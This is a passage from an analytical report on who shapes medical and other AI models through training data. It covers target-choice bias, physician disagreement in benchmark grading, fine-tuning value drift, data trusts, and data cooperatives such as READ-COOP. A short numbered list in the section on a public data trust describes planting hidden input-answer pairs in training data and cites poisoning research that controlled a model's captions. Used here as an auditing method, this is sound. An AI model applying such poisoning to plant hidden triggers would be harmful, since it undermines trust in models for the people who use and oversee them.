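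Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern at scale in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Black patients were significantly sicker than others with the same risk score, as *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a model that accurately predicted spending underestimated Black patients' need.

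Obermeyer's team then changed the target and kept the data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, the team also tried a target that combined health and cost. This reduced bias, measured as the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients over White patients with equal scores, by 84%. These results are unusually strong evidence because a single design decision changed who would qualify.

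That product dates from the 2010s, and event models have since shifted the choice of what to predict from developers to hospitals. Comet's developers did not have to pick one target in advance, because a user can count any event in the futures it simulates. The hospital that deploys the model chooses between predicted strokes, admissions, length of stay and many other outcomes. If it ranks patients by predicted hospital visits, it risks repeating the mistake about cost, even though the model is much better.

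Targets that sound purely medical can have the same weakness. In the Curiosity study, a new case of asthma means a diagnostic code at two outpatient visits or one emergency, urgent-care or inpatient visit. A child who wheezes at home and seldom sees a doctor may never be counted. Even death records are incomplete, because health systems may not hear about patients who die at home.

Demand for such scores is high. In 2023, Ratnaparkhi and colleagues surveyed 941 physicians at American teaching institutions. Of the 651 who lacked confirmed permission to use AI but would adopt it if allowed, 79% wanted to use it to sort patients by risk, the most popular use. Across the whole sample, 62% worried that AI would replicate human biases.

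### Whose ratings and answers guide later training

Developers usually fine-tune a general language model on written answers, then train it on human raters' judgements. In medicine, the largest public record of such judgements comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test contains 5,000 health conversations and, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports, 48,562 physician-written criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion adds or subtracts points.

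For part of the test, physicians also judged whether replies met a set of shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, so a disagreement usually left no majority.

The dataset keeps the conflicting grades, but the benchmark still needs a score, so OpenAI had a model, GPT-4.1, apply the criteria. It agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a grader, but when two doctors disagree, the model's judgement determines whether the reply earns the points. The choice of model also matters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found differences between three strong graders on HealthBench. In a Chinese medical benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 was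 stricter than a grader that the developers had aligned with physicians, although the ranking of the tested models stayed broadly the same.

OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, involved more people in each decision. At least three physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The test is much smaller, with 525 cases.

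Borgohain and Mariathas also found that individual physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while the criterion explained 15.8%. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, but the gap suggests that the people who write the criteria influence the grades more than the physicians who apply them. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written cases would therefore prevent some disagreements, though most of the variation was specific to the case and the data did not explain it.

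The physicians who contribute to a benchmark influence a model's behaviour only if a developer uses the scores to choose between versions of the model or as rewards in training. A criterion about when to send someone to the emergency department then sets how the model balances caution against needless alarm. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals.

### Whether later training outweighs the pool

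The developer's later training might override whatever a model learned from the records, in which case governing the pool would matter little. Developers do try to set priorities directly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on VALUEPRISM, notes that Anthropic's statement of principles for its models tells them to weigh autonomy, protection from harm, wellbeing and equal treatment.

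Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested how much each stage of later training matters. They fine-tuned four openly available models that had not yet had any such training on one of two collections of written answers. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning had large effects early in training. On immigration, one small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model. Its neutrality had nearly peaked less than a tenth of the way through training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed in neutrality and became 15 points more supportive of immigration.

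Training on preferences usually added little. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, so training on them does little to shift the model's values. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in support for climate action under one training method. When Bhatia and colleagues constructed pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, preference training could change the models' stances too.

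The sceptic is partly right about general language models. A few thousand well-chosen answers may shape a hospital chatbot's priorities more than millions of records in its original training data. But Bhatia and colleagues did not study that original training, and they asked political rather than clinical questions. The nearest medical evidence is the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on human choices often brought the models' answers closer to people's.

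The objection has much less force in two other situations:

- A model like Comet gets no later training on preferred answers, so the pool and the developer's choices about it are nearly its only source of patterns.
- A professional body may use its pool for the fine-tuning itself, for example by adapting a general model on its members' letters to patients. The pool then supplies the written answers that had the largest effect in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. If the developer adds another round of training afterwards, the result will depend on how strongly that round pushes in a different direction.

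A body that negotiates with a developer should ask at which stage of training the developer will use its data and what training will follow. Controlling the records alone will give it little influence over a general model that someone else later fine-tunes.

### Which uses somebody approves

The choice of which uses to approve can change how a model affects people without changing its weights. The new Curiosity model predicts recorded death within a year of an outpatient visit with an AUROC of 0.92. Nagarathnam and colleagues mention that clinicians have used such scores to offer home-based care and to discuss patients' goals. An insurer could use the same score to decide whose expensive treatment to question, which would serve its budget rather than the patient's autonomy. England's policy for secure data environments excludes insurance purposes for this kind of reason.

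Approval also determines which models are built and who can examine them. Twenty organisations are validating Curiosity, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, and Epic plans to build it into its records software. Only contributors can access the pool and its applications, so a patients' group that suspected that the model undervalued some people's needs would have to find a contributing hospital willing to investigate.

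Once a model is in use, it can change the pooled data used to train later versions. If a high predicted risk of death prompts a conversation about hospice care, more of those patients may enter a hospice, and their records will help train the next version. That version could then learn the hospital's response to the earlier model as the ordinary course of the illness. This loop follows from how event models learn, but the Curiosity study did not test for it because its evaluation used historical records.

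Researchers could directly test, on a small scale, how governance affects a model's priorities. They could apply two different rules for inclusion or permitted use to the same data pool, train a model under each rule, and compare which treatments the models simulate for identical patients. Cost need not be an obstacle, since Placidi and colleagues trained each of their models on a single graphics processor. Choosing cases would be harder, because both treatments must be medically defensible for a difference between the models to reflect priorities rather than mistakes.

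## Data trusts: managers bound to act for the people in the data

The duty of loyalty in a data trust comes from trust law, which began in medieval England. Landowners leaving for the Crusades transferred their estates to caretakers and often had to fight them for ownership when they returned. The Courts of Chancery sided with the landowners. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, founders can now put almost any right into a trust if they clearly intend to create one, define what it holds and specify who benefits.

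### What trustees hold and what loyalty forbids

Discussions of data trusts usually start from *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), a proposal by the legal scholar Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Lawrence. In such a trust, people pool their legal rights over data about them, and they normally both set up the trust and benefit from it. These rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, and include access (getting a copy), portability (moving data to another organisation) and erasure (having data deleted). The records themselves can stay with the organisation that holds them, such as a hospital.

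This distinction answers an early legal objection. A report for the Open Data Institute argued in 2019 that nobody can hold data in trust because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust consists of rights. For example, a solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account holds in trust for them a right to payment from the bank.

Trustees owe their beneficiaries a fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They may accept a fee, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If beneficiaries sue, the trustees must prove that they acted loyally, impartially, prudently and openly. Delacroix and Lawrence compare a trustee with a conflict of interest to a doctor who prescribes drugs from a company in which she owns shares. By this standard,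 a company that sells products built from patients' records could not be the patients' trustee, because it also owes its shareholders a return.

A contract gives weaker protection than a trust because it commits the parties to its wording, while a trustee has to keep pursuing the beneficiaries' interests in situations nobody foresaw. This matters because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, harm often comes from many small uses of data that each looked harmless when somebody agreed to them.

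Company directors also owe loyalty, but *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) explains that they owe it to the company, even if the company has social objectives. An advisory board is weaker still, since the organisation it advises can usually ignore it.

### The argument for many competing trusts

Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms. They begin by arguing that individuals cannot bargain over their data. Most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to examine each organisation's terms, and they seldom use the rights they have. In one study that Delacroix and Lawrence cite, some large organisations had never received a request for access, although the right had existed for over fifteen years. One person's refusal also has almost no effect on a developer, because a model trained on a million records will perform much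 the same without one of them.

Pooling is meant to correct this, because a developer can ignore one patient more easily than it can ignore a trustee who acts for 100,000. Delacroix and Lawrence cite the precedent of land societies in nineteenth-century Britain, whose members worked together to acquire the freehold land they needed in order to vote.

The next premise is that trusts with different terms would give people a real choice. One might open its data to public-interest research, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might minimise risk. People could choose a trust for their medical data before they fell ill, instead of having to decide on a consent form while waiting for a diagnosis.

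Beneficiaries who dislike a trustee's decisions could move to another trust, and the risk of losing them would give the trustee a reason to act in their interests. For this to work, new trusts must be easy to set up, the data must be secure, and beneficiaries must be able to move their data and have the old copies erased.

Trusts have more bargaining power when they are few and large, but members can switch only if there are other trusts to join. Suppose a developer needs 300,000 records. If ten trusts represent 100,000 patients each, the developer can approach the three with the loosest terms. A single trust with a million patients would be much harder to avoid, but its members would have no alternative. Delacroix and Lawrence expect popular trusts to grow and gain influence, and they accept that legislators might require every trust to share some kinds of health data. A legal minimum of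 protection for all trusts would also limit how far they could compete for developers by loosening their terms.

### Objections to the argument

People may not be able to hand over their data rights to a trust. The GDPR lets them authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints and court cases for them, but the relevant article does not mention the rights of access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that legislation would have to fill this gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute later described a possible workaround: the data subject keeps the right but declares that they hold it for the trustee. The trustee then receives the benefit of the right and must use it according to the trust's terms.

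The rights are also especially weak in medical research. Portability covers only data that a person provided, and only if the organisation relies on consent or a contract to process it. Researchers can refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair their work. A trust for patients would therefore depend heavily on hospitals' willingness to cooperate.

Data trusts are also difficult to fund. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees need liability insurance, who would pay for it, and whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors. Membership fees would discourage poorer people from joining. Charging for access to the data would give the trust a financial reason to approve more projects, even if no trustee profited personally.

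Many people might never choose a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts could empower only those who already understand data, who are the least vulnerable. They suggest enrolling everyone else in publicly funded default trusts, much as employers enrol workers in pensions, and regularly reminding them that they can switch. That would raise membership, but members' freedom to leave puts pressure on a trustee only if they notice what the trustee does.

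Leaving the trust also protects a member much less once a developer has trained a model on their data. A departing member can stop future uses of the data, but the existing weights will still reflect it unless the developer removes its influence, which is technically difficult. The trustee has the most bargaining power before training, when the developer still needs the records, so conditions on the model's target, tests and permitted uses belong in the first agreement.

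### The GP data scheme of 2021 and the pilot that followed

A mass opt-out in England in 2021 was an unplanned test of collective refusal. On May 12, NHS Digital, then the national custodian of health data, told GP practices about a new programme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It would collect patients' records, with codes in place of identifying details, and presume their consent unless they opted out. Over a million people opted out within a month. NHS Digital postponed the programme and promised to redesign it, but Redhead and colleagues saw little sign of progress by late 2024.

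This supports the premise that people have more power together than alone. They could stop the programme, but without a trustee they had nobody to negotiate terms they would have accepted.

The General Practice Data Trust pilot, which ran from April to December 2022, looked for such terms but did not set up a working trust. The team surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs, interviewed 18 people, including ten patients, and held two online focus groups with 22 participants. The focus groups, recruited through the Patients Association's newsletter, had roughly equal numbers of people who had opted out, or would have done, and people who had not. At least ten participants had professional or voluntary roles connected with health and care, so the groups knew more about the subject than most patients. Even among these volunteers, some did not know whether they had opted out, and others had tried to and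 failed.

Participants were generally willing to share their data for research that helped the NHS. They disliked the secrecy of the 2021 scheme, which one compared to "a fox into the hen coop", and they objected to private companies profiting from their records. They wanted to control who used the data and for what purpose. Some wanted patients to make up most of the trust's board. Participants liked the idea of a data trust, but feared that it might turn into another "little silo" or have "a compliant board of trustees".

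Redhead and colleagues looked for a legal form that would give patients some control, make trustees accountable to them, prevent drug companies from getting all the benefits, and provide a remedy when things went wrong. They rejected an ordinary company because its directors would not owe their loyalty to patients. A traditional charitable trust has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts with researchers in its own name. A charitable company can, but it answers to two regulators.

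They chose a charitable incorporated organisation, a form introduced in 2013. It can sign contracts, limits its members' liability and is regulated only by the Charity Commission. They prefer a version in which a wider membership, possibly including patients and GPs, can appoint and remove trustees. Committees could judge researchers' applications and charge companies more than universities. The team doubts that the Commission has the resources to supervise such a large body and suggests another regulator might have to. NHS England would be an awkward choice because it has absorbed NHS Digital.

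The charitable form also changes whom the trustees serve. A charity must benefit the public, so the beneficiaries would include people who had contributed no data. A trustee in Delacroix and Lawrence's scheme could refuse a project that helped the public but harmed the contributors, whereas a charity's trustees would find that refusal harder to justify. A charity suits patients who want to give something back to the NHS, but it offers less to those who want trustees to defend their interests.

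### A public trust for AI training data

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, apply the idea of a data trust to general-purpose models. They propose a national trust that would collect material from the internet, add ratings from paid annotators and data that platforms hold about their users, and license the collection to commercial developers. Its trustees would act for the public.

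The trust's power comes from the licence. In return for the data, developers would pay a share of the revenue from their models, and that money could, for example, support artists whose work had trained an image generator. The trust could also demand regular audits and restrict how a developer released a model. It would decide which unsafe material to keep out of the main training set. Chan and colleagues call that decision value-laden and want a diverse panel to supervise it and publish the reasons.

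A developer who can collect the same data elsewhere has little reason to accept a trust's terms. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping the internet infeasible. They suggest that the law could require the trust's permission for commercial training on scraped data, or that the trust could certify compliant products, as Fair Trade labels do. The government could also let the trust license copyrighted material that developers could not otherwise safely use.

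The trust would then need to check that developers kept their promises:

1. To show that a developer used the trust's data, the trust hides secret pairs of inputs and answers in it. A model trained on the data should give the secret answer when it receives the matching input. Earlier research on sabotaging models suggests that few changes are necessary, since altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images was enough to control a model's caption for a chosen image.
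2. To show that the developer used nothing else, the developer supplies copies of the model saved during training and a record of the data used between them. The trust repeats some of those stretches of training and checks that it gets nearly the same weights.
3. To show that the public is using the model that the trust checked, the cloud provider compares the deployed weights with the approved ones.

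Chan and colleagues had no reliable version of this system in 2023. A developer might train on its own data as well as the trust's, and no known method of choosing which stretches of training to repeat guaranteed that the trust would detect this. If a developer ran the model on its own machines and kept the weights private, the trust could do little to verify the model's training. Companies or governments might also capture the trust's board, and AI-written training data could reduce developers' need for the trust.

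A professional trust would have some advantages over this national one. Developers cannot scrape hospital records from the internet, so whoever controls their release has leverage. If the training took place in a secure data environment, the trust could observe which records the developer used rather than infer this from hidden signals.

### How many data trusts exist

There may be very few working data trusts, though the number is uncertain. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute classed them as a possible model that still needed testing, whereas data cooperatives already existed. In March 2023 Chan and colleagues knew of no initiative to create a trust for training data. Garrido-Merchán wrote in 2026 that data trusts were spreading, but gave no working example in the discussion of data. Loose use of the term also inflates any count. For example, Chan and colleagues mention UK Biobank, a large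 health research resource, as an example of work on data trusts, but it is legally a charitable company.

None of these papers identifies a data trust that has governed the training of a model, so any claim about how fiduciary duty would affect a model's behaviour is a prediction from legal principles.

### When a model helps most beneficiaries and harms a few

Suppose a trust's beneficiaries have 1,000 medical emergencies a year, 50 of them among people with a rare illness. Doctors currently miss the early signs in 10% of cases. A developer offers a model trained on the trust's data that would cut that rate to 6% for most people but raise it to 14% for those with the rare illness.

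| Beneficiaries | Emergencies | Missed now | Missed if the model covers everyone | Missed if the model excludes the rare illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rare illness | 950 | 95 | 57 | 57 |
| With the rare illness | 50 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 64 | 62 |

Undivided loyalty forbids the trustee to approve the model because the developer pays well, or to refuse it to avoid bad publicity, but it does not rank one beneficiary above another. The duty of impartiality requires the trustee to take both groups seriously. That could mean minimising the total number of missed emergencies, which favours approval, or making nobody worse off, which favours refusal. Refusal would also harm people, because doctors would miss 38 emergencies among the majority that they could have caught with the model.

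A good trustee would first try to negotiate a licence that barred use of the model on patients with the rare illness, which would be better than approving or refusing the original offer. The trustee would need separate test results for that group, and hospitals would need to know which patients had the illness. Patients not yet diagnosed would still be at risk.

If no such licence is possible, the trustee must turn to the trust's terms. These could forbid any model that leaves a group worse off than under existing care, or permit small losses for large gains. Delacroix and Lawrence would let people choose between trusts on this basis. A trust's terms can also require its trustees to consult beneficiaries before deciding. If the terms do not cover the question, a court could examine whether the trustee acted in good faith and considered the minority. It would find it much harder to say how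 many emergencies caught in one group justify an extra one missed in the other.

Leaving the trust would not help the minority much. The hospital could still use the model on them, and a developer would lose the records it needs to improve the model for people with their illness. A protective term agreed before training would help them more than a right to leave.

The same reasoning applies to a model that gives advice. Beneficiaries may disagree about when a psychiatric patient's safety justifies detention, just as the physicians in VALUEPRISM did. The trustee's duty of loyalty is to follow the priorities they accepted when they joined, and to turn those priorities into conditions a developer can test, such as a minimum level of risk before the model may recommend detention. If the trust's terms set no priority, the trustee has to choose one, and the model may reflect the trustee's values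 more than those of the people in the data.

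## Data cooperatives and collective licences: control by members' votes

A data cooperative's members own it, elect its board and vote on the main decisions, traditionally with one vote each regardless of how much money they have put in. They benefit through cheaper services, better tools or a share of any surplus.

A trustee has to weigh all the beneficiaries' interests, whereas members of a cooperative may each vote for what suits them, and the majority's decision binds everyone who stays. If the patients in the rare-illness example had formed a cooperative, the majority could have approved the developer's model without giving a reason. But members who dislike how a board behaves can vote it out, while a trust's beneficiaries may have to sue or leave.

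READ-COOP is the only cooperative with a well-documented record of training AI. In *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) report that a year-long search found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use.

### READ-COOP and who may join it

READ-COOP runs Transkribus, a service that turns images of historical documents into searchable text. Users can correct a model's transcription of their scans and train a new model on the corrected pages. Two research projects built the system between 2013 and 2019 with €10.6 million of European Union funding. When the funding ended, the partners founded READ-COOP in Innsbruck, Austria, as a European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives with members in more than one EU country.

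Anyone who could use the service may apply, and the board decides whether to admit them. An applicant whom the board rejects can appeal to the general meeting of members. READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* now gives a membership of more than 250 institutions and individuals in over 35 countries. The breakdown from October 2024, when there were 227 members, shows who had put in the money:

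| Type of member | Share of members | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 45% | 10% |
| Universities | 17% | 19% |
| Libraries | 10% | 21% |
| Archives | 10% | 16% |
| Companies | 6% | 10% |
| Others, such as museums and academies | 12% | 24% |

READ-COOP departs from the tradition of one member, one vote. The *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022) give a private person one vote and an institution one vote for every four shares, up to five votes. Shares cost €250, so a vote costs an individual €250 and an institution €1,000. Only institutions can buy more than one vote, and the five-vote cap stops a rich library from buying control. A second cap limits investing members, such as research funders that do not use the service, to a quarter of all votes.

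### What the members vote on

Members elect and dismiss the board, approve the accounts, set membership fees, and decide how to use any surplus. They can amend the statutes and dissolve the cooperative. They also vote on the "principles of business policy" and strategic direction. This power is the most relevant to AI, because a general meeting could use it to decide, for example, that no outside company may train on members' transcriptions.

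The board of two to five people handles everything more specific. It appoints the managing directors and approves contracts of particular strategic importance, so a deal to license the pooled data would probably need its approval. Members who together hold 10% of the votes can force an item onto the agenda or call an extra meeting, so a group of archives could challenge such a deal if they heard about it in time.

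Members have influenced the product. Terras and colleagues report that managers consulted members about prices and the move from desktop software to a web application, and that members test designs for new features before programmers build them. This influence is valuable, but most attentive software companies also consult their customers. None of the examples concerns which records to train on or how a model should behave.

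READ-COOP's turnout has fallen as its membership has grown. In 2020, 34 of 55 members attended the annual meeting or sent a proxy (62%). In 2025, 75 of 255 did (29%). That is still high compared with earlier research cited by Terras and colleagues, in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance. The 75 members who took part in 2025 held 41% of the votes, about 1.6 times as many per member as those who stayed away, which suggests that institutions with several votes were more likely to take part.

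At that level of attendance, members with just over a fifth of all votes could pass an ordinary motion. To amend the statutes, members with half of all votes must be present and three quarters of the votes cast must be in favour. If too few attend, the board calls a second meeting with no minimum attendance. With the same turnout as in 2025, members with about 30% of all votes could then amend them.

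Under the statutes, a merger, a dissolution or a change of legal form requires the same majority of three quarters of the votes cast, although cooperative law may add other obstacles. Terras and colleagues write that a buyout would be impossible because every co-owner would have to agree, but the statutes do not require unanimity. Members who value the cooperative's independence therefore have less protection than the study suggests.

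### Who owns the transcriptions and the models

Contributors who change their minds have limited power to withdraw their material from READ-COOP. Under its *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), users keep ownership of their documents, transcriptions and training data, but grant READ-COOP a free, worldwide licence to use this material to provide and improve its products. Users can delete what they uploaded, though READ-COOP may keep copies of anything that is not personal data and may charge for guaranteed complete deletion.

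Users can train a model on their own transcriptions and share it with others on the platform, but nobody can take it elsewhere because READ-COOP does not publish the weights. Users can export their images and transcriptions in open formats, so an archive that leaves can train a new model with other software. It would have to pay for training again, and it would lose access to the large shared models that its records had helped to build.

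Thibault Clérice, a researcher at the French institute Inria who reviewed the study, pointed out that until 2024 the terms had stated that users were free to export the files of models they had trained. He believed that READ-COOP had never offered this option, and objected that it had dropped the clause without telling users. Transkribus' *Upcoming Changes to Our Terms and Conditions* (2024), the notice that announced the new terms, does not mention exporting models. It says that the changes will not alter existing practices and that users who disagree can close their accounts. In their published reply to Clérice, Terras and colleagues defend closed models as necessary to keep the business going, but do not discuss the missing clause.

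Their main argument for secrecy is that a large AI company could copy anything READ-COOP published and offer a rival service. Some surveyed members still wanted more openness. Clérice also noted that a competitor, Teklia, publishes its tools and model weights although it is an ordinary company. Whether members or investors own an organisation therefore does not determine how open it is.

### How editorial habits enter a model

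The effect of contributors' choices on a model's behaviour is unusually clear in handwriting models. These models learn from "ground truth", which means page images paired with transcriptions that the trainer treats as correct. *Data Preparation*, a Transkribus user guide, recommends at least 10,000 transcribed words for each writer.

Transcribers have to decide what counts as correct. They can copy an abbreviation as the clerk wrote it or spell the word out. They can keep old spellings, in which "u" and "v" are often interchangeable, or modernise them. Transkribus accepts either approach as long as users are consistent, because the model can learn whichever convention it is trained on.

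The University of Greifswald, a founding member of READ-COOP, chose to spell out the abbreviations in a large collection of legal records from the Baltic region. The project's blog, Rechtsprechung im Ostseeraum (2020), explains that this makes searching easier, since few people would look for "pfessores" when they want "professores". The project's models learned to expand common abbreviations, such as the ending "-en", but had trouble with more complex ones.

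This choice fits the definition of a value priority, although the stakes are far lower than in a hospital. Both options are defensible, since spelling words out helps a legal historian searching thousands of pages, while copying them exactly helps a linguist studying how clerks wrote. The Greifswald models spell words out because the transcribers did, which did not require a vote at a general meeting.

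When a developer pools transcriptions that follow different conventions, the minority's convention can disappear from the output. Suppose 70% of the training examples expand a certain abbreviation, 30% keep it, and nothing on the page shows which convention applies. The model will learn to give the expanded form a probability of about 70%. If the software always prints the most likely reading, it will expand the abbreviation every time.

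A member's influence on the model depends more on how much text it contributes than on its votes. Suppose a national archive contributes five million words and a local historian contributes 10,000. If the developer gives every word equal weight, the archive has 500 times as much influence on the model as the historian, but it can have at most five times as many votes at the general meeting. The developer could reduce the gap by sampling the smaller collection more often, as Placidi and colleagues did with short patient records, but someone would have to decide how much more often.

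Members could avoid part of this conflict by agreeing on a common format. Transkribus lets users copy an abbreviation as written and attach the full word as a tag, which preserves both versions. A cooperative could require this format for its shared models. Tagging would take more work, so small members might need help to comply.

They would also need to know what goes into the models. Dutch Demeter I, a model for Dutch documents, was trained on 18 million words supplied by members including the Amsterdam City Archives and the Dutch National Archives, and READ-COOP names its contributors. But READ-COOP generally keeps training material untraceable to specific documents. Terras and colleagues give several reasons for this, including data protection and a wish not to reinforce academic hierarchies. As a result, a member who dislikes a shared model's tendencies may be unable to find out whose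 transcriptions they came from.

### The 2025 study and its critic

Terras and colleagues conclude that a cooperative can sustain AI infrastructure and give its users a real say, especially when public grants have paid for early development. They accept that READ-COOP may be an outlier. All nine authors had ties to it, most of them as board members, which gave them access to internal records but also an interest in a favourable finding.

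Their survey from autumn 2023 drew 34 responses, over half of them from people who had joined in the cooperative's first 18 months. Twenty-seven respondents felt that their relationship with READ-COOP differed from those with other technology providers. One who disagreed said meetings sometimes seemed "a bit like a marketing event". Only three respondents had joined to influence the cooperative's direction, compared with seven who wanted the discount on purchases, now 10% according to READ-COOP's *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus*. Thirty of the 34 mentioned discounts when asked how an institution benefits from membership.

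Clérice recommended against approving the first version of the paper. He accepted that the cooperative form had kept Transkribus running in the short to medium term, but saw no proof that it explained the growth in users. Transkribus was the first service to offer handwriting recognition to people without technical skills. It also offered free credits and kept models on its own platform, so a university that adopted it could bring in its research partners and then find it hard to leave. Clérice helps to develop eScriptorium, an open alternative, and disclosed this as a possible competing interest.

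Clérice's objection about causes is sound, because the study has no comparison group. Transkribus already had about 20,000 registered accounts in early 2019, before the cooperative existed. The revised paper tones down its claims, discusses these other explanations and adds the attendance figures. A second reviewer, Trebor Scholz, who studies platform cooperatives, approved the revised version. Clérice's published verdict covers only the first version.

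*The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025) treats the Transkribus models as a cultural commons and applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's eight principles for managing shared resources. One principle is that people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. Transkribus users who are not members of the cooperative can supply training data but cannot attend members' meetings or vote. In October 2024, Transkribus had about 235,000 registered accounts, roughly a thousand for every member.

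### Health and farm data

The members of a health data cooperative can be the data subjects themselves, whereas READ-COOP's members mostly hold records about other people. MIDATA, a non-profit cooperative that Swiss researchers established in 2015, lets account holders decide which studies may use their health data. Account holders who become members can also vote on how the cooperative is run.

Salus Coop, in Barcelona, puts more weight on a shared policy than MIDATA, whose members make separate choices. Salus Coop's members donate data under a common licence that reserves it for health research by public-interest bodies and requires the researchers to share their results. This is closer to collective bargaining, because a researcher who wants the data has to accept the same terms for every member's data.

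JoinData, in the Netherlands, handles data from farms, such as milk yields and feed deliveries. Farmers use its platform to authorise one company to pass their data to another. Agricultural businesses, several of them farmers' cooperatives, set up JoinData. A dairy farmer may therefore have a direct say over each transfer but only an indirect vote on JoinData's policies.

| Cooperative | Whose data it handles | Main decision for the people in the data |
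|---|---|---|
| READ-COOP | Archives, libraries and researchers | None, unless they are also members |
| MIDATA | Individuals, about their own health | Which studies may use their records |
| Salus Coop | Individuals, about their own health | Whether to donate under the common licence |
| JoinData | Farmers, about their farms | Which companies may receive their data |

There is little record of data cooperatives using AI. As of October 2024, Terras and colleagues had found no AI platform at any cooperative other than READ-COOP, although their 2025 paper still listed MIDATA as an example of a data cooperative. Outside researchers may have trained models on data from the other three cooperatives, which a search for cooperatives that host AI would have missed. Members would then have influenced those models only through the conditions they attached to the data, since the researchers would have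 chosen what to predict and how to test the models.

### Collective licences for authors and publishers

Collective licensing lets writers and publishers combine their bargaining power without pooling their works in an organisation they run together. Many copyright holders authorise one body to license their works and share out the fees. British universities and companies have long paid for photocopying this way. A UK scheme that opened in 2026 extends the method to training generative AI. The Copyright Licensing Agency runs it with the societies that represent authors and publishers.

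A developer cannot negotiate with thousands of small publishers, and a novelist has little hope of negotiating with a large AI company. Under a standard licence, the developer makes one payment and the licensing body divides it among those who have agreed to take part.

Licensors have strong control over copying. They can demand payment and limit which works the developer uses, for what kind of training, and for how long. They can also prohibit outputs that reproduce long passages. If the developer breaks these terms, the copyright holders may have a claim for breach of contract or infringement.

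Copyright holders have much less control over how a model uses what it learns than over whether it is trained on their work. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts, ideas and general style. A medical publisher can refuse to license its textbooks, but copyright gives it no right to insist that a model trained on them respect patients' autonomy. The publisher could try to write such a condition into a contract, but the developer would have to agree, and somebody would have to define a test of the model's behaviour and pay to run it.

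Special conditions of this sort are harder to get under a collective licence, which is meant to offer one set of terms for many works. An author can join or stay out, and may vote within the society that represents them, but cannot demand a model that shares their views.

### Licences that carry a community's conditions

Some communities have designed licences around their own priorities. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from speakers of te reo Māori and used them to train speech recognition software. Under its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship, it acts as a guardian of the recordings and permits outside uses only if they benefit Māori people.

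When the same organisation holds a community's data, trains the model and decides who may use it, the community has more influence over the model than an author has under a collective licence. The organisation can choose which dialects to record and which pronunciations to treat as correct. Its position is also strong because good recordings of a minority language are scarce, so a developer cannot easily replace them.

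The Mozilla Data Collective, which the non-profit Mozilla Foundation launched in 2025, offers a similar choice to groups that lack their own engineers. Contributors upload datasets, many of them speech recordings, and set conditions for access, such as payment or limits on commercial use. The platform makes it easier to state conditions, but checking a finished model against them is as hard for a language community as it would be for the national data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed.

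### When members' values reach the model

A vote can shape a model only if the members decide something that affects its training. At READ-COOP, the clearest influence on the models comes from the thousands of small decisions that transcribers make about spelling and abbreviations. The general meeting has the power to set a policy on training, but the published evidence contains no example of it doing so. Members' values therefore enter the models mostly through their transcriptions, in proportion to how much each member transcribes.

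Low turnout matters less for members' influence over the models than it does for elections, because an archive that skips the annual meeting still shapes the models with its data. Low turnout becomes serious when the cooperative changes its rules, because the members who attend may loosen the conditions under which an absent archive agreed to share its records.

A more basic problem is that the members may not be the people in the records. Historians have used Transkribus to study baptism records that identify enslaved families in eighteenth-century Brazil. Descendants of those families have no vote unless they join, and the archives that do vote may care more about cheap transcription than about how a searchable database describes a person's ancestors. READ-COOP also received a Gates Foundation grant to transcribe healthcare records from Nigeria. Those patients may still be alive, but the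 cooperative's voting rules give them no say, and a hospital cooperative built on the same model would represent hospitals rather than patients.

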